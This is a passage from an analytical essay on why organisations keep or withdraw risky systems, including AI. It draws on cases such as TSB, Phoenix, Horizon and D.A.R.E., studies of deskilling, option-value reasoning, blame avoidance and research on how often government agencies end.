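Either high removal costs or tight budgets could explain why these old systems remain, and the figures cannot show which matters more. GAO also deliberately chose the worst cases and did not count systems that agencies had retired without trouble, so its list shows how long some systems can last but not how typical they are.

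### TSB, Phoenix and Horizon

Managers who fear replacing a system can point to two well-known disasters, one of them at the British bank TSB. TSB had separated from Lloyds Banking Group but still ran on Lloyds' computers. In April 2018 it moved about five million customers to a new platform, most of them over a single weekend. The data arrived safely, but the new platform did not work properly. Many customers could not reach their money, and some could see other people's accounts. The bank took until December to return to normal, and in 2022 regulators fined it nearly £49 million for failing to manage the move and its risks.

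TSB's old platform had been working, so customers could compare the new service with the one they had lost. But the failure is better evidence about TSB's method than about withdrawal in general. A bank that moves a few thousand customers first can find the faults while most customers still have a working account. Moving customers in stages increases W, because the bank must run two platforms for longer, but it makes a very large loss less likely.

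Canada's federal government had a worse experience with Phoenix, the pay system that replaced a roughly 40-year-old one in 2016. The government expected to save around C$70 million a year. It moved pay work from individual departments to a central office and cut the number of pay advisers by more than half. When Phoenix began to pay tens of thousands of public servants too much, too little or nothing, many of the people who knew how to correct a payslip had already left. In 2018 the Auditor General called the project an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight, and found that the executives in charge had dropped important functions and cancelled a pilot to stay within budget and on schedule.

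Phoenix is the clearest example of the last two steps in the council's story. The Canadian government let its experienced staff go and dismantled the old system before it knew the new one worked, so it could not go back. It then came to depend on Phoenix because public servants had to be paid every two weeks, and it kept using the faulty system for years while it looked for a replacement.

Britain's Post Office kept using an accounting system after its harms were known. From 1999 it installed the system, Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office made the people who ran the branches repay the money or prosecuted them. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs in the software had caused false shortfalls many times. Branches were still using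 Horizon in 2025, after its planned replacement had run late and over budget.

Dependencies explain part of this. Thousands of branches used Horizon to take payments, hand out cash and sell postage, so switching it off would have closed them. The judge had also found the latest version considerably more reliable than the earlier ones. But the worst harm came from treating Horizon's figures as proof that someone had stolen money. The Post Office could have stopped doing that as soon as serious doubts arose, without replacing any terminals. A high W for the whole system is a poor reason to continue its most dangerous use, and anyone who cites dependencies should be able to say which use they justify continuing.

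These cases are famous because they went badly, and successful replacements rarely make the news. They show that removal can cost far more than planned, but a manager can't use them to estimate how likely that is.

### Lost skill

People can lose the ability to do a job that a system does for them, and this may be the hardest dependency to see. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) is a study of a Finnish IT services firm of almost 1,000 people. For over a decade its accountants had used specialised software to work out how much value the firm's equipment lost each year and to fill in the tax forms. In 2015 the firm decided to move to a single general accounting system, which left the accountants to do much of this work in spreadsheets.

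The accountants had trusted the old software so much that they paid little attention to how it worked. When the firm was choosing the new system, they could not list all the functions they needed. "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically," one of them said. Managers rejected one function as a luxury, and the accountants found out what it had done only about a year after the change. It had allocated certain differences between the accounts and the tax returns. Nobody had done this since the change, and the balance sheet no longer matched.

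The accountants recovered their skills by studying the regulations, working backwards from the old software's reports, and writing manuals for one another. The firm also paid for courses and bought advice from the old software's supplier. Their manager disliked the decision to drop the software but thought the staff now understood their work better. In this case the loss of skill was temporary, though it came on top of a permanent increase in manual work.

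The study draws on 18 interviews, but only three of the interviewees had used both systems. They relied on memory, and nobody had tested their skills before or after. One of the two accountants had never done the work by hand, so she had no skill to lose. Her situation may be the more common problem in the long run, as people who remember the manual method retire and their successors never learn it.

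Medicine has better measurements, but they conflict. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres used it on some dates and not others, so the study could compare examinations done without it before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

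*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a withdrawal. Thirteen doctors in Norway worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers used a slightly different measure, the number of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found no significant change between the two phases without AI.

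| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Even with the software's help, doctors at the Polish centres found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Either the doctors lost so much skill within a few months that the software could not make up for it, or something else had changed. A possible explanation is that Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex but could not rule out other differences. The average number of advanced adenomas,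 which matter most for cancer, stayed the same.

The Polish doctors still had the software on other days, so the study does not show how they would have done if the centres had withdrawn it for good. The Norwegian doctors did lose the software, but their study was small. Three of the less experienced doctors carried out 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty still includes a fall of roughly five percentage points, which is not far from the Polish result. The study also had no comparison group that never used AI, so ordinary improvement with practice could have hidden some loss of skill among the trainees.

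A third study, from Japan, found that doctors' detection rates without the software kept improving over three years, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter responding to the study. Examinations without the software also found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of those with it, and the letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, a hospital that withdrew it would lose very little, even if its doctors' skills had declined.

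Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that a few months of AI use is unlikely to cause a large and lasting loss of skill. They are much weaker evidence about a decade of use, which the Finnish accountants had, or about jobs in which AI does the whole task. In colonoscopy, the software only marks suspicious areas on the screen, and the doctor still guides the camera and decides what to remove.

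Programming may be closer to the second kind of job. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had been running experiments in which developers did some tasks with AI and others without. In 2026 it reported that many developers had become unwilling to do the tasks without AI. Some would not take part, and others withheld tasks they did not want to do by hand. This was a problem for the experiment because the remaining tasks were probably the ones where AI helped least.

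A programmer who refuses to work without AI may have lost some skill, or may simply find the work slow and dull, as an accountant would without a spreadsheet. Lost skill would raise W, while slow, dull work reflects a large B. METR's volunteers were also free to refuse, while employees usually have to work with whatever their employer provides. Still, a company that withdrew its AI tools might lose staff to competitors that kept them, and this loss would not appear in any list of technical connections. People can also grow attached to a particular model, as some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o did.

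### The value of waiting

When removing an AI system is costly and the danger is uncertain, it can be rational to wait for better information. Economists worked out this reasoning for investments and nature conservation. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knew how valuable it would be if preserved. Development could not be undone, but the area could still be developed later if it was preserved at first. They showed that preservation therefore has extra value, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk, since it lets people act on what they learn in the meantime.

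Avinash Dixit applied similar reasoning in 1989 to companies entering and leaving a market. A company that closes a loss-making mine will have to pay again to reopen it if prices recover. It should therefore put up with some losses before closing, and the more uncertain the price, the longer it should hold on. An outsider might think the owner was clinging to a failure. An organisation that switches off an AI system similarly faces the cost of rebuilding everything if the warnings turn out to be wrong.

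The earlier example can show how much waiting is worth. Suppose the manager doesn't know whether the system is dangerous, and p is equally likely to be 2% a year or zero, so the average is still 1%. A one-year test will settle the question. The harm would still cost $2 billion, removal $30 million and each year without the system $5 million in lost benefits. Looking three years ahead, the manager can withdraw the system now, keep it running during the test, or pause it during the test. A pause costs an extra $2 million for temporary arrangements. The table compares each option with keeping the system for all three years, in millions of dollars.

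| Choice | If dangerous | If safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw now | +75 | −45 | +15 |
| Keep running, then act on the test | +40 | 0 | +20 |
| Pause, then act on the test | +73 | −7 | +33 |

Keeping the system running during the test is $5 million better on average than withdrawing it at once. The manager accepts a year of possible danger for a 50% chance of avoiding an unnecessary withdrawal. So the dependency view is right that delay can be sensible even when the expected harm already exceeds the benefits.

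The delay is worthwhile only because of the test. If the manager waits a year, learns nothing and then withdraws the system, the average gain falls from $15 million to zero. A year without an accident is almost no evidence that the system is safe, because a dangerous system in this example has a 98% chance of getting through the year without one. It lowers the chance that the system is dangerous only from 50% to about 49.5%. Anyone who proposes to wait should be able to say what they expect to learn and when.

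A pause is better still, because it avoids the danger during the test and postpones the expensive part of removal until the manager knows whether it is necessary. It remains better than keeping the system running if the temporary arrangements cost less than $15 million, which depends on the fallback. The council could have paused its model cheaply in the first month, while the clerks were still there. Once they have left, a pause costs nearly as much as removal, so the low-cost pause in the table is no longer an option.

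Leaving the system running during the test can also make removal more expensive, since more people come to rely on it every month. If W rises by more than $10 million during the year of the test, withdrawing at once is better than waiting. Unless the organisation limits this growing reliance, it gradually commits itself to keeping the system. It can slow the growth by refusing new uses until the results arrive and by having some staff keep practising the work without the system.

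The table treats the harm as money that somebody could repay, which suits a faulty invoice better than a death or a wrongful conviction. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning gives extra weight to avoiding whichever step is harder to undo. A hospital therefore has good reason to keep a system running while it investigates if the system's mistakes are easy to correct and bringing it back would mean rebuilding a department. If the mistakes could kill patients and the supplier can restore the service in an afternoon, the same reasoning favours a pause.

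Hosted models are often in the second position, at least while the provider keeps the old version and the deployer still has a fallback. With open-weight models, publishing the weights is the hardest step to undo, so waiting for a test result is most useful before the developer does that.

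## The case that blame and organised interests protect what exists

On the view that blame and organised interests protect existing systems, a test may show that a system is dangerous without giving the person in charge a personal reason to withdraw it. That person may judge the risk correctly, know roughly how much disruption removal would cause, and keep the system anyway, because they would be blamed for the disruption and probably not for the harm. An organisation can therefore make the wrong decision without anyone in it making a mistake. The people who profit from the system are also better organised than the people it endangers.

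### One official's calculation

Suppose an official runs the system from the earlier example, which has a 1% chance each year of causing serious harm, and expects to stay in post for two years. The chance of harm in that time is about 2%. If it happens, it will bring 10 units of blame, but half will fall on other people, such as the supplier and the predecessor who bought the system. The official's expected blame for keeping the system is

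0.02 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.1

If the official withdraws the system, a service that people use every day gets worse. Everyone knows who gave the order, but nobody sees the harm it prevented, a difference called the attribution asymmetry. The official is certain to take 1 unit of blame, ten times the expected blame for leaving the system running.

The units are invented, but comparing them with the earlier dollar figures shows why the official's calculation differs from the organisation's. Over two years, the expected harm and the cost of withdrawing the system were both $40 million, while the harm from a disaster was $2 billion, or 50 times as much. If blame rose in the same proportion and all of it fell on the official, a disaster would bring 50 units. The expected blame for keeping the system would then be 1 unit, matching the blame for withdrawing it, and the official would be as undecided as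 the organisation. In the example, blame stops at 10 units because an official can lose a job only once, however large the damage, and half of that blame falls on somebody else.

An official who planned to stay in office for ten years would still keep the system, because the chance of harm over that time is nearly 10%, which makes the expected blame only about 0.5. Credit for prevention would add little reason to withdraw it. Even if people could see that a withdrawal had prevented a disaster, and gave the official 10 units of credit for it, the expected credit would be only 0.2, since there would probably have been no disaster to prevent.

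The British police case has the same features. Forces knew who had ordered the higher threshold that lost them leads, but responsibility for a false match is spread across the Home Office, the chiefs and the staff who check each result. This doesn't prove that fear of blame caused the reversal, since forces had good reason to complain about the lost leads.

### Harm through action and through inaction

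Keeping a system running usually requires no decision, so any harm it does looks like the result of inaction. Psychologists have found that people judge harm from inaction more leniently than the same harm from action, a tendency called omission bias.

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students about a tennis player who hopes his opponent will fall ill before a match. In one version, he recommends a salad dressing that the opponent is allergic to. In another, the opponent orders it himself and the player says nothing. The player wants the same result each time, but 65% of the students rated his silence as less immoral than the recommendation. In a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or withholds the truth, 68% rated withholding the truth as less immoral than lying.

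In another of their experiments, the decision-makers included a public health official. An infection had a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage, and its treatment had a 15% chance. The students also rated a version with the two figures swapped. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated inaction 16 points higher than action, averaged across both versions. The gap was 23 points when the official was deciding and 11 when a doctor was, although this difference was not statistically significant. But when treatment was the safer option, the students favoured doing nothing in only 13% of comparisons. One explained that "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred". The bias changed people's ratings far more often than it changed which option they preferred.

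Experiments on vaccination suggest a larger effect. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes a 1990 study in which people imagined that flu would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Most people would vaccinate their own child only if the vaccine killed well under 9 in 10,000. Among the reluctant, the average limit was about 5, so they would let a child face about twice the risk of death rather than cause a death themselves. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 2012), a reprint of that study, reports that people were even more reluctant if a particular group of children was vulnerable to the vaccine, although no test could identify the group and the overall risk was the same.

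Governments have faced this kind of choice over whether to seed hurricanes, which means dropping particles into the clouds to weaken the storm. Baron and Ritov mention an argument against seeding from the early 1970s. Even if seeding reduced the total damage, it would hurt different people, and the decision-makers would be responsible for that harm. A hospital that withdraws a diagnostic system is in a similar position, because some patients will be diagnosed later as a result, and they or their families can find out who ordered the withdrawal.

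Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute that the vaccination experiments show a general bias towards inaction. One objection is that the experiments ask people to balance tiny probabilities, when a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be more informative. *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, by Asch, Baron and colleagues, provides some evidence from real parents. They sent surveys to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine, and found that parents who showed omission bias were more likely to resist the vaccine. But readers of such a magazine may hold unusually strong opinions, and parents' existing distrust of the vaccine may have biased their answers.

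The difference in blame between harmful action and harmful inaction has held up better than some of the results on escalation of commitment. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans, each of whom saw only one version of a story and so could not compare them. People who read about a harmful action still judged it more immoral, and the person more responsible, than people who read about inaction did, by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45, with an uncertainty range of 0.14 to 0.77 and some signs that journals had favoured positive results.

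That meta-analysis found a stronger effect for judgements of morality and blame than for people's decisions, which fits the blame explanation better than the psychological one. Even an official with no bias towards inaction has to consider how others will judge them for withdrawing a system. *The omission strategy*, a 2011 paper by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, proposes that people choose inaction because others condemn it less. In their experiments, participants could take another person's money either by acting or by letting time run out, and they were more likely to let it run out when a third person could punish them.

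Inaction may protect officials less than the students' answers suggest. The meta-analysis found tentative signs that the effect depends on the person's role. *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, an earlier poster on the same project by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, suggests that the effect may weaken when someone has a high responsibility for the person at risk. Unlike a tennis player, who has no duty to look after his opponent's diet, a hospital manager has a duty to patients.

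What counts as inaction also depends on the rules. Baron and Ritov found in 1992 that people favoured change when keeping the status quo required action and changing it did not. If permission to run a system lapses unless somebody signs a renewal, keeping the system requires action, and the signature records who decided to keep it. This is part of the case for sunset clauses.

People do not always prefer inaction. *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995) includes a case in which people thought it better to change a production process than to leave it alone if they did not know how the change had turned out, or knew that it had improved matters. They took the opposite view once they learned that the old process would have done even better. After an AI system is withdrawn, customers and staff quickly find out what it did well, but they cannot weigh that loss against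 a harm that never happened.

### Credit for prevention

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in each US county with the vote for the president's party in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending won votes, at a cost of about $27,000 each. Spending on preparation, such as flood defences, won none, although they estimate that every dollar of it prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation.

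However, invisible benefits do not fully explain these results. When Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals from spending on whole communities, only the payments to individuals won votes. Grants for clearing debris did not, even though people can see the debris disappear. Voters seem to have rewarded money that reached them personally, which is better evidence for the claim that it matters who benefits than for the claim about unseen harm.

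Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Gilens and colleagues also found 11 statewide referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on general election ballots. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums put to voters this way.

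The two studies can both be right. People in the survey knew exactly what each governor had done, whereas most voters never hear about a strengthened flood wall. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study that similarly attributed opposition to poor information about the benefits of preparation, not to a lack of experience with disasters. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief than preparation. An official who publishes the reasons for withdrawing an AI system may therefore get more credit than they expect, although the comparison is limited because flood defences don't require voters to give up a service they use.

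Company managers depend on the opinion of their superiors rather than voters, but they can face the same problem. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and telecommunications. They found that most of the companies rewarded people who rescued troubled projects at the last minute over people who prevented the trouble. The rescuers rose to senior posts and tended to promote others like themselves. One project leader admitted that he had risen this way.

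If a production team stops to fix the cause of its defects, output falls at once and recovers only later, so managers often conclude that the fix has failed and abandon it. Withdrawing an AI system likewise makes the figures worse in the first month, and the benefit may never appear in them. Repenning and Sterman relied on interviews, observation, company records and computer models. Their cases make the mechanism believable but do not show how strong it is, because the study did not measure how much a record of preventing problems affects anyone's chances of promotion.

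### Avoiding blame

The best-known version of the general argument comes from the political scientist Kent Weaver. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argues that politicians mainly want to avoid blame for unpopular actions, and care less about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. This is close to loss aversion, but the bias belongs to the voters, so even a politician who weighs gains and losses evenly would have to allow for it.

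Weaver describes several ways of avoiding blame, and most of them would leave a risky AI system running. A minister can keep the question off the agenda by never scheduling a review, or pass it to a regulator or a panel of consultants. If something goes wrong, the minister can blame the operator who should have checked the result. Another strategy has the opposite effect, because politicians can join the campaign for withdrawal once it becomes popular. If blame avoidance keeps systems running, we should see long delays followed by sudden withdrawals, with little technical change in between. If hidden dependencies were the cause, the withdrawal itself would also be slow, because removing them takes just as long after public opinion has turned.

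Some research suggests that politicians fear blame too much. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, notes that recent studies found voters did not systematically punish governments that cut the welfare state. Voters may be more forgiving than Weaver thought, or governments may cut only where they expect to escape punishment. If the latter is true, the findings are weak evidence of how voters would react to the cuts governments avoided. According to a summary of Miller and Reeves's *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, leaders who accept responsibility in a crisis do better with the public than those who deflect it. An official who openly accepts responsibility for the disruption might then lose less than the full unit in the example.

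### Organised interests

An official who considers withdrawing a system will also hear from those who benefit from it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake are easier to organise than large groups whose members each have little. Suppose the $20 million of yearly expected harm in the example is spread over two million people, and the supplier earns $3 million a year from the contract. Each person would gain an average of $10 a year from withdrawal, which is not worth an afternoon at a public meeting, while the supplier can easily pay for a lobbyist. When the harm comes, it may ruin a few people who would have had every reason to campaign, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be.

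Political scientists began to study the ending of government programmes as a distinct subject in the 1970s. Eugene Bardach argued in 1976 that politicians rarely attempt it, partly because the fight is so unpleasant. People whose jobs or services are at stake will fight much harder than those who think the money could be better spent elsewhere. He also thought politicians gain little from ending programmes, since they build their reputations by starting new ones. A politician who closes a programme makes enemies immediately, while the savings may not arrive until a successor is in office.

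Peter deLeon added other obstacles in 1978. People design institutions to last, and an agency under threat can change its methods or find a new purpose. Its staff, clients and suppliers may form a coalition to defend it. Laws and contracts can require the government to continue, or to follow a long procedure before stopping. For an AI system, the legal obstacle might be a five-year contract with a large exit fee, or a regulation that requires officials to use the system's score. AI developers also have a commercial interest in keeping models on sale.

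Bardach thought programmes were more likely to end after a change of administration, during a period of upheaval, or when the government reduced the harm to those who lost out. Similarly, California banks were found to write off more bad loans after senior managers left. New leaders can blame their predecessors for past failures, and they owe less to the people who want the programme to continue. These arguments explain why endings are difficult, but finding out how rare they are requires counting the agencies that survived and those that didn't.

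### D.A.R.E.

The American drug-education programme D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education) is a useful example because the evidence against it was public and no accident forced anyone to decide whether to keep it. The Los Angeles police and school district started it in 1983. Uniformed officers taught weekly classroom lessons on drugs and how to refuse them, usually to children aged 10 or 11. By the 1990s about three quarters of American school districts used it.

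In 1994 Susan Ennett and colleagues combined eight evaluations of the drug-education programme D.A.R.E. and found that it had taught children something about drugs but had very little effect on whether they used them. Donald Lynam and colleagues followed about 1,000 pupils for ten years and reported in 1999 that the programme had made no lasting difference. Most school districts kept D.A.R.E. during these years.

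The blame explanation fits D.A.R.E. well. A school board that dropped the programme could expect angry parents and a headline about giving up the fight against drugs. If it kept the programme and a former pupil later became addicted, nobody would blame the lessons. The programme also had organised supporters, including the police departments whose officers taught the classes and the national organisation that ran it. For several years federal law reserved some drug-prevention money for lessons of this kind.

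In a study published in 2005, Sarah Birkeland, Erin Murphy-Graham and Carol Weiss asked local officials why they had kept the programme. Many officials knew about the evaluations. Some said they had never expected a few lessons to stop children from using drugs, and others valued the friendly contact between children and the police, which most evaluations did not measure. These answers could be excuses, but they could also be sincere descriptions of B, the benefit of keeping the programme. The lessons were cheap for schools and seemed to do little harm, so the mistake, if it was one, was fairly small. A board might well have been more cautious about a programme it thought was dangerous.

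In 1998 the federal Department of Education began to require evidence that the prevention programmes it funded worked, and some districts then dropped D.A.R.E. The organisation announced a new curriculum in 2001 and, when that also gave disappointing results, adopted a different one in 2009. As deLeon would have predicted of an organisation under threat, it kept its name and police officers, while the original lessons mostly disappeared about 15 years after Ennett's review. The case also shows that a funding rule can slowly push out an ineffective programme without any scandal.

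### When keeping a system becomes the bigger risk

If blame keeps systems in service, decision-makers should be more willing to withdraw a product when they can more easily be held responsible for the harm it does. American vaccine makers behaved this way in the 1980s. Baron and Ritov note that the law held them liable for injuries from even well-made compulsory vaccines, but not for failing to produce a vaccine. Leaving the market was therefore the safer choice. After many lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine, several companies stopped making it, and in 1986 Congress created a compensation scheme to protect the supply. The vaccine prevented far more harm than it caused, so liability drove these companies to withdraw a useful product.

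The asymmetry also reversed at General Motors. Some of its engineers had known for about a decade about a faulty ignition switch that could cut a car's power and disable the airbags, but the company began to recall the cars only in 2014, after people had died. It dismissed 15 employees that year and later paid $900 million to settle a federal criminal case. In 2014 it also issued more than 80 recalls, most of them for other faults, covering about 30 million vehicles. Those faults had not become more dangerous, but managers had just seen what could happen to people who ignored one.

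Both of these changes followed injuries, and public inquiries tend to come even later. Most of the former Post Office executives who had to explain publicly what they had known about Horizon did so in 2024, many years after the prosecutions. An official who expects to leave in two years has little reason to worry about an inquiry that may be fifteen years away.

Insurers can act sooner because they have to put a price on harm before it happens. In 1976, before a swine flu vaccination campaign had begun, American insurers refused to cover the vaccine's makers, and Congress had to take on the liability so that the campaign could go ahead. In late 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An exclusion does not force a company to withdraw anything, but it makes the finance director aware that the company would have to pay for the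 harm itself.

A written warning can also change the official's calculation before anything has visibly gone wrong. Suppose that ignoring a warning would triple the blame for a disaster to 30 units and leave the official with all of it. The expected blame for keeping the system is then 0.02 × 30, or 0.6 units, which is six times as much as before but still less than the 1 unit for withdrawing it. But if the warning is already public, the official can point to it when people complain about the disruption. That might halve the blame for withdrawing to 0.5 units, less than the expected blame for keeping the system.

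| Warning | Expected blame for keeping | Blame for withdrawing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1 | Keep |
| Written, but secret until after a disaster | 0.6 | 1 | Keep |
| Public before the decision | 0.6 | 0.5 | Withdraw |

These figures are also invented, but two of the earlier cases fit them. The British police chiefs went back to the old threshold more than a year before the public could read the test results. Oregon's child welfare department stopped using its screening tool soon after a news story about it. Two cases are weak evidence, and the Oregon department may have had other reasons, but the cases suggest that a warning has more influence when outsiders know about it.

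Heavier blame for ignoring warnings also gives people a reason not to write them down. In all the companies that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers hid serious design problems because they feared how managers would react. At one company, they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid known faults, hoping someone else's would come out first. An organisation that punishes managers for overlooking documented dangers may therefore end up with fewer written warnings, unless its testers report to someone other than those managers.

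## The case that programmes and algorithms are ended more often than supposed

Horizon, D.A.R.E. and the US Defense Department's 60-year-old computer system attracted attention because they lasted, while a programme that closes quietly after three years is rarely noticed. Sceptics therefore think that the usual examples of persistence are a poor guide to how often organisations end things, and that loss aversion, hidden dependencies and blame may explain a weaker tendency than these examples suggest. The longest record for checking this is on government agencies, because political scientists have spent about 50 years counting how many survive.

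### How many agencies survive

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 agencies, about 15%, had disappeared. The result fitted a common belief that agencies almost never close.

A later study, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002), found that agencies ended more often. It used an official government directory to trace 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 (59%) had ended by the close of 1997. Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%, but Lewis's own article gives 62%.

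The gap is even wider when expressed as a yearly risk. Lewis's data cover 6,550 agency-years (an agency-year is one agency existing for one year), so 251 endings amount to a risk of about 3.8% a year. At that rate, half of all agencies would be gone in 18 years. Kaufman's 15% over 50 years is about 0.3% a year, at which half would still exist after two centuries.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of agencies. An agency that started in 1933 and closed in 1943 did not exist at either of Kaufman's two dates, so he could not count it. Lewis adds that Kaufman looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may last longer than independent ones. According to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010), many of the agencies Kaufman studied carried out core functions of the state, and Kaufman himself admitted that his selection leaned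 heavily towards continuity.

The rate of endings also depends on which agencies are counted. Lewis describes Kaufman's result as 27 endings among 421 agencies, or only 6%, where 421 is the number for both dates together. But more than half of the 421 were counted only because they existed in 1973, so none of those could have been among the 27.

Lewis's sample may slightly overstate how often agencies end. It leaves out agencies created before 1946, and he thinks Congress created more of those by law. In his data, agencies created by law were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by the executive.

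Boin and colleagues' study of the 63 federal organisations created in President Franklin Roosevelt's first term helps to reconcile the two results. Of these organisations, 54% lasted no more than 12 years, but 16 (25%) still existed in 2007, after more than 70 years. Few ended in between. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, similarly found that an agency's risk of ending peaks about five years after it starts.

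When most programmes and algorithms either end early or last for decades, a survey of those still running will find mainly the long-lived ones. Suppose a company launches ten AI systems a year, of which five last two years and five last twenty. After twenty years, it will have about 10 short-lived and 100 long-lived systems running. An auditor would then find that 91% of the running systems are long-lived, even though half of those the company launches end after two years.

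So the sceptics are right that famous survivors are weak evidence about the typical programme. But if AI systems follow the same pattern as agencies, the ones that nobody drops in the first decade could stay for a very long time.

### What counts as an ending

Kaufman treated an agency as the same one as long as it continuously kept its organisational boundaries. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. When all three change, some of the staff and work carry on.

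Three American closures in the mid-1990s show how much "ending" a programme can cover. Only the closure of the Bureau of Mines comes close to what most people would mean by it, because Congress eliminated the bureau along with its staff and most of its functions. Congress also ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency, but most of its people and work moved to the US Geological Survey. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated transport, it created a new board to carry out the remaining functions.

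*Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviews twelve studies of how often public organisations end. The share that ended ranged from 37% to 75%, and the yearly rate from 0.4% to 3.1%. Some researchers counted only complete disappearance, while others included mergers, splits or even a new name. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) uses one of the broader definitions and follows 723 British public bodies that work at a distance from ministers.

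| Study | What counts as an ending | Period | Share ended | Share per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | A break in organisational boundaries | 50 years | 15% | 0.3% |
| Boin and colleagues | Abolition, merger or split | About 74 years | 75% | 1.0% |
| Lewis | Abolition, or a change of name, location and functions | 51 years | 59% | 1.2% |
| Greasley and Hanretty | Abolition, merger, renaming or other reorganisation | 23 years | 58% | 2.5% |

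The last column divides the share that ended by the length of the study. For Lewis this gives a lower figure than the 3.8% above, because many of his agencies existed for only part of the period. The study with the broadest definition has the highest rate, but the studies also cover different countries and decades, so definitions probably explain only part of the difference in rates. The 75% for Roosevelt's organisations stands out, but it accumulated over a period more than three times as long as the British 58% did.

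Glor (2013) reviewed studies of how often organisations of all kinds end and found the highest average rates among US federal bodies, ahead of private firms. These rates don't measure the same thing, because a firm that closes usually stops trading, while a closed agency often hands its work to another one. In *Termination, aggregation, or replacement?*, Yesilkagit (2021) studied 483 Dutch agencies and found that different kinds of reorganisation had different causes, which is a good reason to count them separately.

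A similar distinction matters for risky systems, between removal, where the organisation stops doing the work in that way, and replacement, where a similar system takes over. Replacement may fix a danger that comes from a fault in one product, as the British police hope their new face-matching algorithm will. But it may leave most of the danger in place when the use itself is the source, such as searching millions of custody photographs for a suspect. Lewis accepts that the US government rarely gives up a function once a law has established it, so his count is good evidence that organisations end but much weaker evidence that their activities do.

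The causes of these endings also have little to do with evidence of harm. Lewis found that a US agency's yearly risk of being ended was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party from the president in office when the agency began. Carpenter and Lewis found that US agencies were less likely to end when the government was running high deficits, apparently because closing an agency costs money at first. A manager with a one-year budget faces the same obstacle. In Britain, however, Greasley and Hanretty found that heavy government debt made endings more likely, while a change of party made no difference.

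### Forty campaigns against algorithms

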